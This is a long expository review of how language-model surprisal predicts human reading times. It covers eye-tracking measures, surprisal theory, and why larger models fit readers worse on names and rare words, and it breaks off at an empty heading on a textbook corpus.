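# Language-model surprisal and how people read factual content

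## Surprisal, eye movements and three meanings of "fact"

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, gives each possible next word a probability. The surprisal of the word that appears is the negative logarithm of its probability. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, use surprisal because it predicts reading times. On average, people look longer at words with high surprisal. Engineers use closely related quantities to find where a model may be inventing something in the text it writes.

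Both uses involve facts. A reader who meets an unfamiliar birthplace in a newspaper may slow down at it or look back, and a model whose training data lacked that birthplace may spread its probability over many towns before it writes one. No study found so far measures surprisal, reading time and the reader's knowledge of each stated fact together, so whether the two responses correspond has to be judged from experiments that each address part of the question.

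### Surprisal and entropy

For a word $w_t$ that follows the words $w_{<t}$, Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, define surprisal as

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Because the logarithm is base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A word that the model is certain of has a surprisal of 0 bits, a word with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 has 10. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the multilingual model mGPT. After "The soup was seasoned with", "salt" has a surprisal of 2.96 bits (a probability of about one in eight) and "coriander" has 8.58 bits (about one in 380).

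Entropy describes how spread out the model's probabilities are before the next word is known. It is the average surprisal of all the words that could come next, with each word weighted by its probability:

$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w \mid w_{<t}) \log_2 p(w \mid w_{<t})$$

A word can have higher surprisal in a low-entropy context than in a high-entropy one, as two invented examples show. In the first, the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and ten other words 0.01 each. The entropy is only 0.8 bits, but if one of the ten appears, its surprisal is 6.6 bits. In the second, sixteen words have a probability of 1/16 each. The entropy is 4 bits, five times as high, but whichever word appears has a surprisal of only 4 bits.

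Surprisal and entropy also differ in timing. A word's surprisal can affect readers only after they encounter the word, as *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) points out, whereas entropy exists beforehand and could affect how much time they set aside for the word. Some evidence suggests that it does. When Wilcox and colleagues added entropy to a statistical model that already contained surprisal, predictions of reading time improved in 8 of 11 languages, though significantly in only 3. Replacing surprisal with entropy made the predictions worse in 7. When a model is generating text, "token uncertainty" covers both high entropy and a low probability of the chosen token.

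### From tokens to words

Language models predict tokens, which are often pieces of words, and a rare name may span several. A word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model splits "Tupelo" into "Tup" and "elo", and gives "Tup" a probability of 0.02 and "elo" a probability of 0.95 after "Tup". The whole word then has a probability of 0.019 and a surprisal of 5.6 + 0.1 = 5.7 bits, nearly all of it from "Tup", which has no meaning by itself.

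Text can be divided into words in more than one way. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, use the example of "don't". The language model GPT-2 splits it into "don" and "'t", the conventions of the Penn Treebank (a widely used corpus of parsed English) split it into "do" and "n't", and a rule that splits text at spaces leaves it whole. Commas are harder still, because a comma belongs inside "1,000" but ends a clause in "end, he said". The choice of unit affects results. In tests on English readers, surprisal improved predictions of the time people spent on word-like units but not on single characters. Kiegeland and colleagues warn that the sizes of such improvements can't be compared across kinds of unit, because each kind produces a different set of observations.

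Entropy is also difficult to compute over whole words, because a word can consist of any number of tokens and an exact value would require a sum over infinitely many combinations. Wilcox and colleagues instead used the entropy of the next token alone. This value may be low at the start of a name because many candidates share their first letters, even though the model's probability is spread across many names.

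### How researchers time readers

In self-paced reading, a person presses a button to reveal each word in turn, and a computer records the time between presses. The method is cheap, but it is an odd way to read, and it reduces everything that happens at a word to one number. The slowdown caused by a difficult word also tends to show up late, on the words that follow it, an effect called spillover.

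Eye tracking leaves the whole text on the screen while a camera follows the reader's eyes, which move in jumps and pause between them. Each pause is a fixation, and a movement back to an earlier word is a look-back. In *OneStop* (Berzak et al., 2025), a set of eye-movement recordings from 360 English readers, people never fixated 36% of the words in a paragraph during ordinary reading, and 23% of the jumps away from a fixated word went backwards.

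Several measures come out of one such record. Take the sentence "The singer was born in Tupelo in 1935" and an invented reader whose eyes make seven fixations:

| Fixation | Word | Duration (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | singer | 210 |
| 2 | born | 190 |
| 3 | Tupelo | 240 |
| 4 | Tupelo | 110 |
| 5 | born | 180 |
| 6 | Tupelo | 160 |
| 7 | 1935 | 220 |

First-pass time, or gaze duration, is the time spent on a word before the eyes first leave it. For "Tupelo" that is 240 + 110 = 350 ms. The eyes then go back to "born", which is a look-back. Go-past time runs from the first landing on "Tupelo" until the eyes move beyond it to the right, including any rereading on the way. That is 240 + 110 + 180 + 160 = 690 ms. Total time counts only the fixations on the word itself, which gives 510 ms.

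A reader's difficulty with the name might show up in any of these measures. Pausing for a long time before moving on produces a long first-pass time, while glancing at the name and then returning to the start of the sentence may produce an ordinary first-pass time and a very long go-past time. The distinction matters because Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, found that surprisal accounts for forward reading much better than rereading in grammatically difficult sentences.

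### Surprisal theory

*A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) introduced the idea that surprisal measures mental effort. A reader partway through a sentence has several possible grammatical analyses in mind, and each new word rules some of them out. Hale proposed that the effort at a word depends on the total probability of the analyses it eliminates, and he used a computer parser to predict reading time word by word.

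Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived the same quantity in a different way. He assumed that a reader assigns a probability to every possible complete structure of the sentence, and that the effort at a word is how much the word changes those probabilities. He measured the change with relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and proved that it always equals the word's surprisal. For example, if three structures have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the next word is compatible only with the last two, the word's probability is 0.5 and its surprisal is 1 bit. The probabilities of the two remaining structures must now add up to 1, so they double to 0.6 and 0.4. The relative entropy is 0.6 × log₂ 2 + 0.4 × log₂ 2, which is also 1 bit. In general, the probability of every remaining structure grows by the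 same factor, one divided by the word's probability, so the relative entropy depends only on the word's probability and not on the details of the structures.

Levy concluded from this that surprisal is a "causal bottleneck". Grammar, topic and anything else a reader brings to the text can change a word's difficulty only by changing its probability. On this account, knowing where a singer was born should make a sentence about the singer's birthplace easier to read exactly to the extent that it makes the town's name more probable. A false statement should be hard to read only to the extent that the reader did not expect it, and whether it is true should have no separate effect.

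The theory uses the reader's own probabilities, which nobody can observe. Kiegeland and colleagues note that researchers use a trained language model's probabilities instead. An older substitute is the cloze task, in which people supply the next word of an unfinished sentence. It draws on human expectations directly, but it is nearly useless for improbable words, because a name with a probability of one in ten thousand would appear about once in ten thousand answers.

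### How many milliseconds per bit

Reading time rises roughly linearly with surprisal. Smith and Levy (2013) established this in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, using the eye movements of 10 people who each read about 51,500 words of British newspaper text and the self-paced reading times of 35 students. The linear relationship held from words that were almost certain to words with a probability of one in a million. In the eye-movement data, the slowdown began on the surprising word and continued on the next one. In self-paced reading, it began only on the next word and lasted for three words. The total delay was nearly the same in both.

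If readers simply guessed the next word and were delayed by a fixed amount whenever they were wrong, reading time would depend on the word's probability itself rather than on its surprisal. A word with a probability of one in a thousand would then take practically as long to read as a word at one in ten thousand. Surprisal theory predicts a longer reading time for the less probable word, because its surprisal is 3.3 bits higher. The review *Prediction in reading* explains that, on this logarithmic account, going from a probability of 0.05 to 0.1 has the same effect as going from 0.5 to 1, because both double the probability. The difference between the two accounts matters for names and dates because most of them are improbable to most readers, and on the guessing account, differences in their surprisal would have almost no effect on reading time.

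The evidence favours a straight-line relation between surprisal and reading time. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, compared the rival shapes on six collections of reading data with more than 2.2 million data points. The straight line did best of the fixed shapes they tried, and a curve free to take any form did no better. The main contrary result comes from a self-paced reading experiment that Brothers and Kuperberg published in 2021, *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*. Shain and colleagues reanalysed its data with probabilities from GPT-2 and found a logarithmic effect of probability, which is a straight line in surprisal. FORRT's atlas of replications lists a 2026 eye-movement replication by Buggy and colleagues that also found a logarithmic effect.

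Wilcox and colleagues found that each additional bit of surprisal lengthened first-pass time by 2 to 4 ms in all eleven languages they studied, and they cite Smith and Levy's earlier estimate of 3.75 ms for English. In the larger English sample of Berzak and colleagues, with surprisal from GPT-2, one bit added 1.2 ms to the first fixation, 2.3 ms to first-pass time and 6.7 ms to total time. These effects are small. If a word is 10 bits more surprising than its neighbour, or about a thousand times less probable, readers look at it for about 23 ms longer on the first pass, compared with an average first-pass time of about 215 ms. We can learn very little from one reader's behaviour at one name, and the experiments depend on averaging over many readers or many words.

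Before estimating these slopes, Berzak and colleagues followed common practice and left out numbers, words with punctuation attached and words missing from their frequency list. Smith and Levy had likewise dropped words that contained numerals, stood next to punctuation or did not occur in a large British corpus. Dates, quantities and some of the rarest names are therefore absent from the data behind the milliseconds-per-bit figures. These analyses did not test whether the line extends to such words, though it seems reasonable to suppose that it does.

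### Statistical fit

A slope measures how much reading time increases with each extra bit of surprisal. How much surprisal helps to predict reading times is a separate question, because long words and rare words also take longer to read. "Coriander" is less probable than "salt" after "seasoned with", but it is also longer and much rarer overall.

Researchers separate these influences by building two statistical models. The baseline model predicts the reading time of each word from its length and frequency, and usually from the same properties of the preceding words, to allow for spillover. The target model has surprisal in addition. Both learn from one part of the data and then predict the rest. If $y_t$ is the observed reading time of word $t$ and $f$ is the probability density that a model gives to it, the gain from surprisal over $N$ held-out words is

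$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\log f_{\text{target}}(y_t) - \log f_{\text{baseline}}(y_t)\right]$$

This is the statistical fit of surprisal. A positive value means surprisal provides information about reading times that word length and frequency don't. Wilcox and colleagues obtained values between 0.012 and 0.040 across their languages, using first-pass times and mGPT. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.02 means the target model assigns a typical observed reading time about 2% higher probability density than the baseline does. This improvement is slight for any single word, but it is solid evidence over thousands of words.

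How to measure word frequency is still unsettled, and the choice is likely to matter for rare names. Counts from a separate word list can differ from the frequencies implicit in the language model used to calculate surprisal. Hopton and colleagues estimated frequency and surprisal from the same model and still found that frequency can predict reading time better. Readers may slow down at an unfamiliar town's name partly because the string of letters is rare.

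Fit is also averaged over all the words in a text, most of which are articles, verbs and other words that no particular fact depends on. A model can therefore fit reading times well overall and still fit them poorly for names. This problem has become more pressing as models have grown, because the largest ones now fit human reading times worse than some smaller ones do.

### Three meanings of "fact"

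Whether readers and models respond alike to facts is three separate questions, and an experiment that answers one may not answer the others.

(a) Do they respond alike to fact-bearing words, the names, numbers, dates and technical terms on which the truth of a statement depends?

(b) Do they respond alike to the difference between a true statement and a false one?

(c) Do they respond alike to the information a reader is looking for?

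*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives an example that shows the difference between them. The sentence begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", and the correct continuation is "Tupelo". Readers who know this are more likely to predict the word and should have less trouble with it. Many readers never learned the fact or have forgotten it. A large language model was probably trained on many statements of the fact and retained it. The table below gives probabilities for the three cases and adds the false continuation "Memphis", the city that many people associate with Presley. All the probabilities are invented. The added first-pass time is the surprisal multiplied by 2.3 ms per bit, the figure from Berzak and colleagues. In the model's row, it is the delay an analyst would predict for every reader from the model's surprisal.

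| | Probability of "Tupelo" | Surprisal | Added time | Probability of "Memphis" | Surprisal | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that has the fact | 0.9 | 0.2 bits | 0.3 ms | 0.05 | 4.3 bits | 10 ms |
| Reader who knows the fact | 0.5 | 1 bit | 2 ms | 0.125 | 3 bits | 7 ms |
| Reader who does not | 0.0005 | 11 bits | 25 ms | 0.25 | 2 bits | 5 ms |

For "Tupelo", the model approximates the informed reader fairly well but misses almost all of the uninformed reader's delay. Averaging over readers makes this hard to see. If half of them know the fact, the mean delay is about 14 ms, which matches neither group. Wilcox and colleagues averaged each word's reading time over all readers before fitting their models, which is a sensible way to reduce noise but also removes differences in knowledge. The calculation has a further limitation, since the 2.3 ms come from a model's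 surprisal values and might be different if the readers' own probabilities could be measured.

The "Memphis" sentence is false, but the uninformed reader finds it far less surprising than the true one and, if surprisal alone determines the difference in reading time, reads it faster. The informed reader and the model both find the true sentence less surprising. Low surprisal therefore shows that a statement matches what the reader or the model expects, and it indicates truth only when those expectations are correct. The table leaves out validation, the checking of a statement against what the reader knows and what the text said before. An informed reader may well pause at "Memphis" for longer than 7 ms because the statement is wrong, and that extra delay would be evidence against the causal bottleneck.

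Predictability also differs from familiarity. Smith and Levy observe that writers avoid saying what is already obvious, so a sentence stating an obvious fact can be easy to understand but still improbable. For example, everyone knows that Presley was a human being, but few would expect to read a sentence saying so.

A reader's purpose can change while their knowledge and the text stay the same. Someone who has just been asked where Presley was born may linger on "Tupelo" because it answers the question, but may pass over it when reading for pleasure. A model's surprisal for the word, computed from the paragraph alone, is the same in both cases. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) found that reading time still rises roughly in line with surprisal when people read to find an answer, but surprisal predicts it less well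 than in ordinary reading.

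## Names in news articles and stories

In studies before about 2022, the language models that predicted text best also predicted reading times best. Oh and Linzen recount that this relationship reversed when researchers adopted much larger models trained on far more text. Names contribute more to the reversal than almost any other kind of word, so the reversal is directly relevant to whether readers and models respond alike to words that carry facts.

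### Larger models, poorer fit

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families. Models in the same family were trained on the same text and differ mainly in their number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The four GPT-2 models ranged from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the five GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 20 billion, and the eight OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion. All are old by the standards of late 2026.

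The reading data came from two collections. Natural Stories contains the self-paced reading times of 181 people who read ten English stories, totaling about 10,000 words. The Dundee corpus, which Smith and Levy also used, contains the eye movements of ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler took go-past times from it, so their measure includes rereading. Their baseline model used each word's length and its position in the sentence. For the eye movements, it also used the length of the eye's jump and whether the reader had fixated the previous word. Oh and Schuler then added the surprisal from each language model in turn.

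In every model family and both collections, the smallest model improved the predictions most, and each increase in size made the fit worse. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of model family and reading data. The exception was GPT-2 on Natural Stories (p = 0.07), where the trend line was fitted to only four models.

According to *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), a May 2025 release of the Natural Stories corpus fixed a one-position error in how words were matched to self-paced reading times. If Oh and Schuler's copy contained the error, some of the delays in their analysis belong to neighbouring words. The Dundee results are unaffected by the correction and show the same trend.

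### Where the errors grow

To find the words responsible, Oh and Schuler examined the residual errors, the differences between the observed reading times and those each statistical model predicted. They labelled every word with its part of speech, its place in the sentence's grammar and whether it belonged to a proper name. They could identify names by their capital letters because the analysis already left out words at the beginning of sentences. They removed the pronoun "I" and the names of fictional characters in Natural Stories by hand.

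For each group of words, the researchers measured how steeply the average squared error rose as the language models got better at predicting the text. They set aside the group with the steepest rise, then repeated the search on the remaining words. They considered only groups that contained more than 1% of the data.

Names came first or second in all six searches. Other nouns and adjectives also ranked high. The predicted reading times for all of these words were too short, and the error was greater when the surprisal came from a larger model. The average surprisal of the nouns and adjectives typically dropped by more than 2 bits between the smallest model and the largest. The predicted times were too long for some function words, such as modal verbs ("could", "must") and conjunctions.

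Oh and Schuler ran this search on the half of the data they had set aside for exploration and did not test the ranking on the other half. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because names ranked near the top for two separate groups of readers, one that pressed buttons as they read and one that read freely.

### Why the predicted times for names are too short

A name usually consists of several tokens, and the first of them gives away the rest. Suppose that "Presley" makes up one word in a million of all English text, which on its own would give it a surprisal of 19.9 bits. After "Elvis", a model might give it a probability of 0.97, or 0.04 bits. The difference between the two values is the pointwise mutual information of the two words:

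$$\log_2 \frac{p(\text{Presley} \mid \text{Elvis})}{p(\text{Presley})} \approx 19.9 \text{ bits}$$

The first name removes almost all of the surname's surprisal. Within a word, the first token does the same for the rest, as with "Tup" and "elo" in the earlier example. Most of a name's surprisal therefore falls on its first token, which is also where engineers look for signs that a model is inventing a name.

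Even a small model can predict "Presley" after "Elvis". Larger models can also complete many less famous names, so their surprisal on those names is lower than a small model's, but readers don't speed up to match. Oh and Schuler cite earlier experiments in which names such as "Elvis Presley" took longer to process than common nouns such as "a singer", apparently because a name brings to mind what the reader knows about its bearer. This extra processing time can explain why readers in general are slow on names, but not why the error grows with the size of the language model, because every comparison uses the same readers and reading times.

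The errors on function words are a side effect of the errors on names. A statistical model uses a single slope to convert bits into milliseconds for all words, so when the surprisal of names and nouns shrinks, the slope has to rise to fit the same reading times. As an invented example, suppose that delay is proportional to surprisal, that there are five function words for every name, and that the true delays are 23 ms at names and 7 ms at function words. A small language model gives names 10 bits and function words 3 bits, and a slope of 2.3 ms per bit fits both. A large one gives names only 6 bits but still gives function words 3. The slope with the smallest squared error is now about 3.0 ms per bit, which underestimates the delay at names (18 ms) and overestimates it at function words (9 ms). In the real data, too, the surprisal of the modal verbs changed little, differing by less than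 1 bit between the smallest and the largest models.

### Facts that readers never learned or have forgotten

Oh and Linzen attribute the low surprisal of names to large models retaining far more facts than any reader does. They give three reasons for this difference. First, the training text includes a great deal of factual writing, such as Wikipedia. Second, models train on far more text than a person could read. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on up to 15 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. Third, people forget most of what they read, while researchers can extract long passages of training text from models word for word.

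Besides Presley's birthplace, Oh and Linzen discuss the astronomer Carrington, whose name appears in a short passage in the Provo corpus, another collection of eye movements. They compared Llama 3's five most probable next words with the five most frequent answers from 41 people who guessed the word in a cloze task. Llama 3 gave high probabilities to the names of astronomers, including Carrington. Oh and Linzen use the example to show that models have much more factual knowledge than average readers. But the example is a single word, and 41 guesses reveal little about names that readers find improbable.

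They also argue that the way models learn makes their predictions differ from people's. Training rewards a model only for predicting the exact next word, which encourages it to give "Tupelo" a high probability and other towns a much lower one. People's expectations depend more on meaning, so a reader who doesn't know where Presley was born probably finds any plausible city somewhat predictable. If this is right, training a model on less text would not be enough to make its predictions resemble a reader's.

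Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence "observational and preliminary". Most of it comes from ordinary texts such as newspaper articles, in which nobody varied how familiar the facts were. They propose an experiment that would connect reading behaviour to knowledge directly. Researchers would time people as they read sentences about real people, places and things, and use a questionnaire to find out whether they knew each fact. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment yet.

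It would be better to give people the questionnaire some weeks before they read the sentences, because answering it just before would remind them of the facts, and answering it just afterwards would partly measure what they had learned from reading. The effect should be large enough to detect, since the invented probabilities given earlier for "Tupelo" imply a difference of about 23 ms between readers who know the fact and readers who don't.

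The explanation could also be tested by editing models so that they lose facts most readers don't know, as Oh and Linzen suggest. If the edited models' surprisal fitted reading times better at the names involved in those facts, but not elsewhere, factual memory would be a much more convincing cause.

### Word frequency

The search through the residual errors controlled for word length but not word frequency. Most names are rare words, so the result could apply to rare words in general, with names as the clearest example.

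Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) examined this possibility in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*. They added a fourth family of models, Pythia, and two more collections of eye movements, Provo and GECO, the latter recorded from 14 people reading an Agatha Christie novel. This time the baseline included word frequency, estimated from about 33 billion tokens of text. They divided the words in each collection into five equal groups by frequency and looked at how the error changed with model size in each group.

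In all four collections, smaller models had their greatest advantage on the rarest fifth of words. These words also had the largest errors and the largest difference in surprisal between large and small models. The baseline already included word frequency, so the result isn't explained simply by people reading rare words slowly. Readers apparently don't predict rare words from context the way large models do.

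Copies of the Pythia models saved throughout training also show when this ability develops. During the first 1,000 training steps, models of every size gave rare words similar surprisal, and learning to predict those words improved the fit to reading times. From step 2,000 onwards, the larger models became better than the smaller ones at predicting rare words, and the errors in predicting reading times from their surprisal grew. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, had already found that the fit peaks at around step 1,000, when a model has processed about two billion tokens. By the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, the smallest Pythia model fitted best and the largest worst.

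Their second experiment helps explain why earlier studies found the opposite relationship. They trained eight models, the largest of which matched the smallest Pythia model, and found that below a certain size the fit to reading times also got worse. A model needs some capacity to learn what readers expect. Earlier researchers mostly used small models trained on modest amounts of text, and in that range better prediction still improved the fit.

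Word frequency accounts for more of the evidence than factual knowledge does. It applies to the adjectives and common nouns as well as the names, and to GECO, a detective novel in which relatively few words depend on facts about the real world. But it doesn't explain how large models predict the affected words, and knowing facts is one way to predict a rare word.

Oh, Yue and Schuler limited how much of the preceding text the Pythia models could use. Without the earlier text, predictions worsened more for larger models than for smaller ones, so part of the larger models' advantage had come from words far back in the text. But with only the last nine tokens, the larger models still predicted rare words better. This result doesn't show whether they knew more facts or more set phrases, because nine tokens can include "Richard" before "Carrington" as well as "Presley was born in the city of".

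### Short word sequences

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose a different explanation, based on how little time readers have. They suggest that ordinary reading times depend mainly on statistics of very short word sequences. The simplest of these is the bigram probability, the probability of a word given only the word before it. Large models have learned much richer patterns, which on this view make their surprisal a worse predictor of reading times.

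The argument depends on timing. People spend less than 250 ms on an average word, and their eyes need more than 100 ms of that to prepare the next jump. Michaelov and Levy estimate that a reader is committed to leaving a word at most 450 ms after first landing on the previous one. The brain responses that researchers associate with working a word into the meaning of the sentence come later. So although the reader would already have recognised the previous word, its contribution to the meaning would often come too late to affect how long the eyes stay on the current one.

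They began by counting word sequences in six large collections of text. In Provo, surprisal based on single words and word pairs correlated best with reading times, and sequences of three or more words did progressively worse. They then followed three families of language models through training. A model's surprisal correlated best with reading times at the stage when it most resembled surprisal from these simple counts. For first-pass time in Provo, a model's correlation with reading times and its correlation with bigram surprisal rose and fell together, with a coefficient of 0.986 or higher in all three families. The figures for GECO were nearly as high.

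If this explanation is correct, factual knowledge should have very little effect on the first pass. In "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", the bigram probability of "Tupelo" depends only on the word "of", so it is the same whether or not the reader knows Presley's birthplace. But "Presley" comes immediately after "Elvis", so a bigram count would make the surname highly predictable for readers too. The explanation therefore predicts that large models should go wrong mostly at names that depend on distant context, and much less at the second half of a famous name. Michaelov and Levy did not look at names separately, so this prediction remains untested.

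The high coefficients should be read with some caution because they compare correlations across successive versions of the same models, which are far from independent. They also use reading times averaged over all readers, which cannot show differences in knowledge, and the underlying correlations did not control for word length. Michaelov and Levy's account mainly concerns the first pass, and knowledge may still affect later rereading. They do not claim that readers use only short sequences.

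### Leaked test texts

Many of the texts in reading experiments are available online. If an article was in a model's training data, the model might assign low surprisal to the names in it because it had memorised the passage. Larger models memorise more, so memorisation could produce the whole pattern even if larger and smaller models had the same general knowledge.

Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched Pythia's training data and a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data for the texts of five reading corpora. They recorded the longest run of tokens that each passage shared with the training text. Only some of the short Provo passages occurred in full, most of them fewer than ten times among billions of tokens. The overlaps in the other corpora were short compared with the passages.

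The researchers then trained three new models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on text that never shared more than 11 consecutive tokens with any of the reading passages. The larger models still fitted reading times worse in all five corpora. When the researchers deliberately trained the same models on the test passages, the larger models' disadvantage grew. Leakage can therefore exaggerate the effect but is not needed to produce it. However, even the largest new model had less than 1% of the parameters of the biggest model in the 2022 comparison.

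Oh, Zhu and Schuler conclude that larger models predict names and rare words better because they learn more complex associations between words, not because they memorise exact sequences. The study makes memorised passages an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out memorised facts. Its filter removed passages with the same wording, but a training text could still say in other words where a person was born or what an astronomer discovered. A model that connects "Presley", "born" and "Tupelo" has learned a fact as well as an association between words.

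### Predictions from inner layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. Normally only the last layer's output is converted into probabilities, and the work described so far takes surprisal from those. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) applies the same conversion to inner layers, skipping the layers that follow. This technique, called the logit lens, roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped early. The paper also uses the tuned lens, a variant with an extra correction fitted for each layer.

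Kuribayashi and colleagues tested 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and found that surprisal from inner layers usually fitted reading times better than surprisal from the last layer. For first-pass times in the Dundee corpus, the average statistical fit was 0.018 in the second fifth of the layers and 0.010 in the last fifth. For self-paced reading in Natural Stories, it fell from 0.024 to 0.007. When they compared each model's best layer, large models generally fitted reading times as well as small ones or better.

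Picking the best layer after measuring the fit favours large models, because they have more layers to choose from (the models had between 6 and 64). But the result does not depend on just a few layers. In models with at least a billion parameters, typically around 80% of the inner layers gave a better fit than the last layer of any model in the same family.

The improvement was greatest for long, infrequent words, the ones on which the last layer does badly. Kuribayashi and colleagues also found that surprisal from early layers resembles bigram surprisal and that the resemblance fades with depth, which agrees with the explanation from short sequences. A large model seems to form a prediction that suits readers and then refine it with context that readers have not used, or have not used yet. Slower measures support this interpretation. When people had to choose the right next word from two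 candidates before they could continue, later layers fitted their response times better. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites a further study in which shallow layers suited ordinary reading and deep layers suited grammatically difficult sentences.

Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, predicted reading times in five languages without using probabilities. They used the whole list of numbers that represents a word in each layer of a language model. In English, lists from early layers tended to predict first-fixation and first-pass times better than surprisal did. In the Provo corpus, for example, they reduced the squared error for first-pass time by 57 ms², compared with 40 ms² for surprisal. For total time in the same corpus, surprisal did better, reducing the error by 291 ms² compared with 198 ms² for the lists. The margins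 varied widely between portions of the data. The best predictor also changed with the language, and in Greek surprisal did better even for first-pass time.

An early layer's list describes the current word, including features related to its form and frequency, as well as the context before it, so its success in predicting first-pass times may have little to do with what readers expected. Tsipidi and colleagues attribute this success to low-level properties of words and structure. They used no model larger than 1.3 billion parameters, and in their data the logit lens usually worked best near the last layer. They consider this consistent with Kuribayashi and colleagues' finding that early layers have an advantage mainly in larger models.

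Neither study examined names separately. It would be useful to know whether a large model's surprisal for "Tupelo" is still high in the layers that fit readers best. If so, those layers would resemble a reader who does not know the fact and would presumably be a worse fit for a reader who does.

### A novel, news and encyclopedia articles in Chinese

If large models predict reading times poorly because they have learned too many facts, they should do worst on factual texts. Results for Mandarin Chinese from October 2026 seem at first to confirm this. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained five models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on eye movements from three kinds of text. The table shows how much surprisal improved the prediction of total reading time, averaged over the later part of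 training. The values are sums over all observations, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel, 30 readers | 1216 | 2219 | 2506 | 2610 | 2642 |
| News reports, 98 readers | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages, 39 readers | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

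Every increase in model size improved the fit on the novel, but the largest model did far worse than the smallest on the encyclopedic passages. The news reports fell in between. Medium-sized models fit total time best, and the fit to first fixations declined steadily from the smallest model to the largest. The texts followed the same order during the largest model's training. Its fit to total time fell between its peak and the end of training by 3% on the novel, 24% on the news reports and 85% on the encyclopedic passages.

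We would expect this pattern from Oh and Linzen's explanation, but it is weak support because there was only one collection of each kind, and the two also differed in their readers and length. Zhu and colleagues point out that their design cannot separate the effect of fiction from that of the novel's other peculiarities. The English results also count against a simple division between fact and fiction. Oh, Yue and Schuler found that larger models fitted worse on the Christie novel, and Oh, Zhu and Schuler found the same with models they trained on leakage-free text.

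Short sequences do not explain the Chinese results either. As training went on, the largest model's surprisal moved away from three-word statistics by the same amount on the novel as on the news, yet its fit to reading times declined much more on the news. Models that stayed closer to short-sequence statistics fit reading times better on the news reports and mostly on the encyclopedic passages. On the novel, the opposite was true over the whole of training for all but the smallest model. Zhu and colleagues mention as a possible reason that the three-word statistics came from Wikipedia, which may suit a novel badly. Their results also show that surprisal predicts reading times in Chinese, which two earlier studies with smaller samples or less suitable models did not find.

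### Facts or rare words

Names differ in what a model needs to predict them. For "Presley" after "Elvis", it needs only a familiar phrase. If an article has already mentioned someone, the model can find the name in the preceding text, which it remembers much better than a reader does. It needs the fact itself only in cases such as "Tupelo" after a sentence about Presley's birthplace. Oh and Schuler's search put all of these names in one group. Oh and Linzen later described the result as showing that models assign lower surprisal to names "like *Tupelo*", which require accurate factual knowledge, but only some of the names in the analysis require it, and nobody has counted how many.

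Studies of several model families, using both self-paced reading and eye tracking in English, give strong evidence that large models predict rare words better than readers do, and that names are among the words most affected. The Chinese novel shows that this does not hold for every text. The evidence that factual knowledge is responsible is much weaker. Adjectives show a similar error, and few of them state a fact that a reader could have learned beforehand. Dates and quantities would provide a cleaner test, but they did not form a group of their own in the search.

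Researchers could reduce some of the uncertainty with existing recordings by separating the first word of each name from the later ones, and first mentions from repetitions. If the error still grew with model size at the first word of a newly mentioned name, phrases and repetition could not be the cause, and factual knowledge would be a more likely one. But without a measure of each reader's knowledge, the recordings can't show whether the readers who slowed down were the ones who lacked the fact.

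Small models fit readers better on average, but a large model may better fit readers who know the facts. Oh and Linzen mention evidence that some training on specialised texts helps a model predict how experts read, but that too much makes the predictions worse.

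## Physics and biology students reading textbooks

If a language model mispredicts reading times because its training differs from what the reader has learned, training it on material closer to the reader's knowledge should improve its predictions. Students are convenient for testing this because their subject roughly indicates what they have read and learned. Škrjanec and Demberg (2026), in *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times*, trained one copy of a language model on biology and another on physics, and used both to predict the eye movements of biology and physics students.

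### The Potsdam Textbook Corpus

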